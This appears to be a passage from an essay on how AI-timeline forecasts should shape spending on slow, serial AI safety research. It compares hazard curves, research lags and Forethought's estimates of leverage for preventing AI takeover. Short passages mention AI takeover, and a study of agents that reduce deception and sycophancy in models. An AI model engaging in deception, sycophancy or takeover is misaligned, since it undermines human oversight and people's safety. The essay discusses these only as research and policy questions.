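### Spending most after the most likely date

In an alternative version of Cook and Corlouer's model, a community can either build its capacity (people, skills, trust and money) or use it on direct work that goes out of date quickly. They called heavy use of capacity "crunching". In every case they tried, the heaviest crunching began after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

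Cook and Corlouer's explanation was that waiting makes sense as long as the community grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI, as seen from today, declines. Their inputs meet this condition. They assumed that capacity grows 40% a year at first and 20% eventually. After its peak, the yearly chance of AGI falls by at most about 14% a year with the 2030 median and 6% with the 2040 median, and the discount rate adds only 2 percentage points to these declines.

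The result is also less strange than it sounds, because the most likely year in a log-normal distribution comes well before the median. This version used a wider curve with a median of 2030 and a most likely year of about 2024, so heavy crunching after 2024 could still come before the probability that AGI had arrived reached 50%.

The criticism applies more strongly to the inputs. Few communities can grow by 20% a year for decades, and a log-normal curve gives almost no chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year or two. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving more weight to the next few years would raise early spending.

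### Adding a ten- or twenty-year lag

Neither model includes a delay between spending and results. Dickens assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, rushing research is wasteful, but whatever the funder buys is useful immediately. Replacing x_R(t) with x_R(t − L) in their research equation adds a lag of L years, so spending in the last L years before AGI contributes nothing. The last-dollar test then compares the return with h(t + L), the hazard when the results are due.

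If the hazard is constant and the funder has no other use for the money, a research lag of L years doesn't change the best spending timetable. Nothing the funder buys can help if AGI arrives within L years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the remaining wait has the same probability distribution as it does today, because a constant hazard is memoryless. The lag therefore only multiplies the gain by S(L), the probability that AGI doesn't arrive within L years.

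But funders usually have other uses for money, and those become more attractive. Cook's related model for funders of global health and animal welfare, *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, divides money between projects that help immediately and projects whose benefits last for years, counting each year's benefit only if AGI has not arrived by then. When Cook moved the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030, the best plan was to spend more on the immediate projects. A lag would similarly move money from slow research towards influence and quick research.

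When the hazard rises over time, a lag also changes the timetable for spending. The table uses the earlier curves with a ten-year median and shows the hazard that the funder should compare with the return today.

| Lag | Fixed hazard | Rising in proportion to time | Peaking in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 20 years | 6.9% | 27.7% | 3.5% |

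If money earns 5% a year and research has no lag, a funder facing the rising hazard can hold some money back for 3.6 years, until the hazard reaches 5%. With a ten-year lag, that date passed more than six years ago, and with a twenty-year lag, more than sixteen years ago. Any money meant for slow research should therefore be spent now. Even if the money grew by 20% a year, as Cook and Corlouer assumed for 2022, waiting a year would lower the expected results of a twenty-year program by about 10%.

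If the hazard peaks in year ten, a twenty-year program loses 3.2% by waiting a year, which is less than the 5% return. Waiting then looks slightly better, but only if the extra money can buy more research of the same kind later. It can't if the program's steps have to be done in sequence.

A clear warning that AGI is about to arrive, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, is also much less useful to slow research. A program that needs ten years would gain nothing from six months' notice. In their model, being able to spend 10% of the money in the six months before AGI raised the chance of success by 36%. Cook later acknowledged that Phil Trammell had found a subtle problem in how they modeled this, and he had not recalculated the result. Their main results assume no warning, so they don't depend on this figure.

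The missing lag between research and its results matters most when Dickens applied his model to people instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labor it needed, that recruiting and training increased its workforce by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labor into research. If that research took twenty years, its first results would come in 2070, two decades after the median arrival date.

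## When research that matures late is still worth starting

The calculations so far have mostly given a result the same value whenever transformative AI arrives, provided the result comes first. But many arguments for and against slow research are about how much the result would be worth, or how much good any work can do if AI arrives late. Writing the expected value as a product keeps these questions apart:

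expected value = S(T) × V × L.

S(T) is the survival probability at the maturity date T, and V is the payoff, the size of the result if the program gets the time it needs. L is leverage, the good that a unit of work does given when transformative AI arrives. Leverage can vary with the arrival date, so L here is an average over all dates after T, weighted by their probabilities. The hazard rate affects L as well as S(T), because it determines how long after T transformative AI is likely to arrive.

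### Ord's book and his guess about best options

Ord's advice in his essay for Forethought is mainly about S(T). In his example, a book that takes five years to write has a 1 in 5 chance of being too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. Before he wrote *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI might be too close, but he is glad he went ahead.

He also guessed, more generally, that about half the time, an option that takes five to ten years to produce results will still be someone's best option after they take AI timelines into account, if it was their best option before. He thinks this because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

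To see how this guess depends on the hazard rate, we need to assume how much better the best option usually is than the next best. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of its being more than r times as good is 1/r. Then half of best options are more than twice as good as the next best, and a third are more than three times as good. On this assumption, Ord's "half the time" implies a total penalty of about a factor of two for slow options.

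Now compare an option that takes seven and a half years with one that takes one year. If the hazard is constant and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, the risk of finishing too late favors the quicker option by a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of 1.5 can represent neglectedness, which Ord also counted. He expects AI safety to be less neglected later, which makes direct work more valuable now. The table keeps the 1.5 and changes only the hazard.

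| Hazard rate | S(5) | S(10) | How often the slow option stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 in 5 within five years | 80% | 64% | 50% |
| Rising in proportion to time, 1 in 5 within five years | 80% | 41% | 41% |
| Starting at the fixed rate and growing 20% a year | 68% | 24% | 32% |
| Threshold example with steady growth in effective compute | 51% | 2% | 11% |

Ord's argument about the book holds up well even in the last row, where a five-year project needs to be only about twice as good as something that pays off immediately. His guess about best options is less robust because it also covers projects of up to ten years. In the last row, a ten-year project would have to be about fifty times as good.

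Ord thinks people who work on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or doing foundational research. He argues that these projects can have very large payoffs because they compound. Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organization he helped to launch in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how large V can be, but both are successes, so we can learn little from them about how large it usually is.

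### A more crowded field

Ord noted that neglectedness can matter more than the risk of finishing too late, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) modeled how in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done on it. One more unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done before they need the solution. If AI arrives late, x is larger, so each unit adds less.

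He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at the following fifty:

value of early-arrival work / value of late-arrival work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁).

Here 1 marks early arrival and 2 marks late arrival. The p's are the probabilities of arrival in each period, the n's measure how relevant today's work will be, and the r's are the total resources each problem will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians is 3.3, so work for early arrival came out about three times as valuable as work for late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. Only five people guessed the resource ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using those answers with the other medians unchanged would give results from about 0.5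 to 10.

Those probabilities are now out of date, but the mechanism still applies. Suppose the total work on alignment grows at a rate g. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, leverage then shrinks in proportion to exp(−gt), where t is the arrival date. If the hazard is fixed at h, the expected value of a result that matures in year T is proportional to

exp(−(h + g)T).

Growth in the field therefore acts like an additional hazard. With the book's hazard of 4.5% and a field growing at 20% a year, a result that takes five years to produce is worth 29% as much as the same result delivered today. It would be worth 80% as much if the risk of being too late were the only discount.

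This penalty is smaller if the yearly chance of transformative AI rises over time. If that chance rises in proportion to time but still gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, the project keeps 53% of its value. Compared with a constant yearly chance, AI is less likely to arrive in the first year or two, when leverage is highest. If it arrives after year five, it also tends to come sooner, before the field has grown as much.

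The penalty also depends on the assumption that later researchers could do the same work. But if a program's steps must be done in sequence over twenty years, researchers who start in 2036 can't finish it by 2046, however much money the field has by then.

Work that attracts more work can also avoid the penalty. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that effort on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. Adding 1% to the total today then adds 1% at every later date, and with logarithmic returns that increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is then the ratio of probabilities multiplied by the ratio of past work on the two problems. The median guesses gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the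 two models.

### Foresight, growth and serial depth

Cotton-Barratt was building on Ord's 2014 paper on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. One consideration in that paper, which Ord called nearsightedness, favors waiting because people are bad at judging what will be useful decades ahead. Someone might spend ten years on AI safety and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

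The other considerations favor starting early. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later, and training early gives people more years to use their skills. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is also more useful the sooner it happens. Research with many steps that must be done in order needs an early start to get through them all.

Ord therefore recommended focusing on growth, training and strategy for about a decade and leaving most specific research until afterwards. At the time, the median estimate among surveyed experts for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade Ord described is now over, so by his schedule specific research should get more attention.

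As with money in the last section, growth helps only while it outpaces the hazard. Forethought's note on short timelines puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, at 10% to 25% a year. On the earlier curves with a ten-year median, the fixed hazard is 6.9%, which growth at either rate always outpaces. The hazard that rises in proportion to time passes 10% after about seven years and 25% after eighteen. A twenty-year plan to build up the field can therefore look excellent under the fixed hazard but fail under the rising one, because its last years of growth come too late.

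A funder who waits two years for better information can still finish on the original date by hiring a larger team, but only if the work can be divided among many people. If each step depends on the one before, the research matures two years later. That delay reduces its chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives, and the reduction is much larger when the yearly chance of transformative AI is rising.

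The next table shows how much a program would have to improve, through what the funder learns, to justify a two-year wait. It uses the curves with a ten-year median.

| Length of the serial program | Improvement needed, fixed hazard | Improvement needed, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 15% | 36% |
| Twenty years | 15% | 79% |

Suppose that waiting would make a ten-year program ten times as valuable, the size of effect that Ord had in mind. A funder could wait up to 33 years for that improvement and still come out ahead under the fixed hazard, but only a little under 11 years under the rising hazard. Poor foresight can therefore still justify a delay, but only if foresight improves fairly soon.

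Serial depth was the consideration Ord felt least certain about. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he wasn't sure how far ahead research needed to start.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives reasons to doubt that AI will soon remove the problem by supplying millions of researchers. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI experiments have a similar structure, since some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work.

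Trammell still expects automation to speed up innovation greatly, and he says researchers have barely studied how tight these limits are. Faster chips and more capable AI researchers could shorten each step. But a funder shouldn't assume that AI could finish the last fifteen years of a serial program in a few months. The same limits would slow AI research too. If they are tight, the hazard rises more slowly, and the serial program has more time.

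### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In January 2026, Forethought published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which compares leverage, or how much good people could do, in three scenarios, setting aside how likely each one is. In these scenarios, developers fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Transformative AI, as this comparison of programs defines it, might come somewhat later.

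It separates two ways of doing good:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover.

Most alignment research aims at takeover impact. Preventing AI-assisted coups or improving public reasoning is mainly about trajectory impact.

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated how good the future would be if there were no takeover. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding four kinds of failure: extreme concentration of power, other global catastrophes, people in power whose values aren't good enough, and failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems. A score of 1 would mean a near-best future was certain.

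| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's 0.14 looks like a mistake, since the four probabilities listed for 2045 multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16, avoiding a takeover on Mia's numbers is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 75% more than in the 2045 one. On Will's numbers, the differences are 54% and 58%. Early arrival scores lower mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Late arrival scores lower mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's are likely to have more influence.

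Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent takeover probably have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. People who can do direct work now should focus on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably have the most leverage if AI arrives in more than ten years, because society is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

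Mia and Will have little confidence in these numbers. They call the work a rough research note and say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They consider how they divide up the question more important than the answers. Their scores for the 2027 scenario also differ by a factor of almost five. Their ratios between scenarios are closer, but they discussed the considerations with each other, so their agreement isn't independent.

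The ten-year alignment research program can help only if transformative AI arrives after 2036. The estimates don't assign extra value to preventing a takeover when AI arrives late. They value preventing one in the 2045 scenario at between 75% and nearly 100% of the value of doing so in the 2027 scenario.

If the ten-year program finishes in time, transformative AI arrives on average about 14 years after that under the constant hazard with a ten-year median, and about 5 years after under the rising one. On Forethought's numbers, there is more leverage for preventing takeover when AI arrives earlier in this period. A rising hazard therefore slightly increases the value of a ten-year program that finishes in time, although it severely reduces the twenty-year program's chances of doing so.

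### How much leverage would be enough

Suppose a quick project is ready almost at once but helps only if transformative AI arrives before year T, perhaps because its methods go out of date. A slow program matures in year T and helps only if AI arrives later. If their payoffs are the same size, their expected values are equal when

leverage if AI arrives late / leverage if AI arrives early = (1 − S(T))/S(T).

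This differs from the earlier break-even multiple, which compared two results that both stay useful once they exist.

| Program and forecast | S(T) | Leverage needed in late-arrival worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, fixed or rising hazard, ten-year median | 50% | 1 times |
| Twenty years, fixed hazard, ten-year median | 25% | 3 times |
| Twenty years, hazard that peaks in year ten | 24% | 3.2 times |
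| Twenty years, rising hazard, ten-year median | 6% | 15 times |
| Twenty years, Kokotajlo's March forecast | ~12–13% | ~7 times |
| Twenty years, Ord's forecast | ~37–43% | ~1.3–1.7 times |
| Twenty years, expert panel | ~66% | ~0.5 times |

The leverage of research that aims to prevent takeover depends on how much the research reduces the risk and how valuable the future would be without a takeover. The value of the future is no higher in Forethought's 2045 scenario than in its 2027 one, so all the extra leverage would have to come from a larger reduction in risk. If AI arrives late, a unit of work would have to reduce the risk three to four times as much under the fixed hazard, and 15 to 20 times as much under the rising hazard. That seems unlikely, since according to the note there will probably be fewer great opportunities for risk reduction on long timelines.

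Trajectory impact has a similar limit. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% when AI arrives early, it can at most double when AI arrives late. Any further increase in trajectory impact has to come from better opportunities to improve the future, and the authors are unsure whether those become more or less common with time.

The calculation also favors slow research by leaving out the value that some quick projects will still have if AI arrives late, for example by training a research community that can move on to other problems. For these projects, greater leverage in late-arrival worlds raises the value of both the quick and the slow project and does less to close the gap between them, so the case for the slow one has to rest on its payoff.

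Even so, a low survival probability rarely means that the whole field should spend nothing on slow research. Suppose returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, so that the first money spent on a problem does much more than the last. A field with a budget B that spends x on slow research and the rest on quick projects should maximize

S(T) × ln(x) + (1 − S(T)) × ln(B − x).

If leverage is the same whether transformative AI arrives early or late, the best share of the budget for slow research equals S(T). For the twenty-year program, that is 25% under the fixed hazard and about 6% under the rising one. If late arrival has three times the leverage, the 6% becomes 17%. A program that needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything is an exception, because a 6% share may be too small to start it.

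An individual funder should consider what the rest of the field already supports. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that professionals already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, although he says the full portfolio is hard to know. If he is right, slow research gets less than its share, and an extra dollar spent on it does more good than the survival probability alone suggests.

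### If nothing near-term can work

Another argument for slow research starts from deep pessimism. Suppose AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon and no near-term approach can reduce the risk. Near-term work then has a payoff of zero, so even a program with a 1% chance of finishing in time is a better bet. This holds under both a fixed and a rising hazard, because lowering S(T) can't push a slow program's expected payoff below zero. MIRI's interest in enhancing human cognition reflects similar pessimism.

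The argument's weak point is that its premise, that nothing near-term can work, has to be almost certain. Researchers have tried few near-term approaches thoroughly, and the untried ones haven't been shown to fail. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that nothing near-term can work. In the remaining 10% of cases, a near-term project has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, so its overall chance is about 1%. A slow program would have a 5% chance if it had twenty years to finish. Under the fixed hazard with a ten-year median, its overall chance is 1.25%, slightly better than the near-term project's. Under the rising hazard, its chance is 0.3%, and the near-term project is about three times as good. A small doubt about the premise is therefore enough to make the choice depend on whether the hazard is fixed or rising.

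There is also some evidence that near-term work can help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. But these tests are only proxies for how AI behaves in use, and a pessimist can reply that the failures we should fear are ones nobody has a test for.

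### Unfinished research as guidance for AI

The calculation so far assigns no value to a program that is incomplete when transformative AI arrives. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can direct future AI researchers, who would otherwise rely more on their own judgment about what to study. In a comment, Charbel-Raphaël objected that short timelines still make such work less useful, probably by a factor of 10. Theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy, and a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas. If unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value, the expected value of the twenty-year program becomes V × L × (S(T) + 0.1 × (1 − S(T))). The share of its value that survives then rises from 25% to 33% under the fixed hazard and from 6% to 16% under the rising one.

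Nikola Jurkovic replied to Vladimir_Nesov that this goal calls for different priorities. Researchers would need to make their agenda credible enough for AI companies, or the AI systems they defer to, to pursue it. They should also prepare to supervise AI agents, and leave engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort. Chen and colleagues later ran a partial test, and found that 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the AI agents chose their own direction. However, the agents in both groups had read the same literature and could use benchmarks to check whether a method worked. Theoretical research has few such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so AI trained on human approval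 may make mistakes there that reviewers miss. A human agenda could be most useful for theoretical research, but people will also find it hardest to judge the agenda there.
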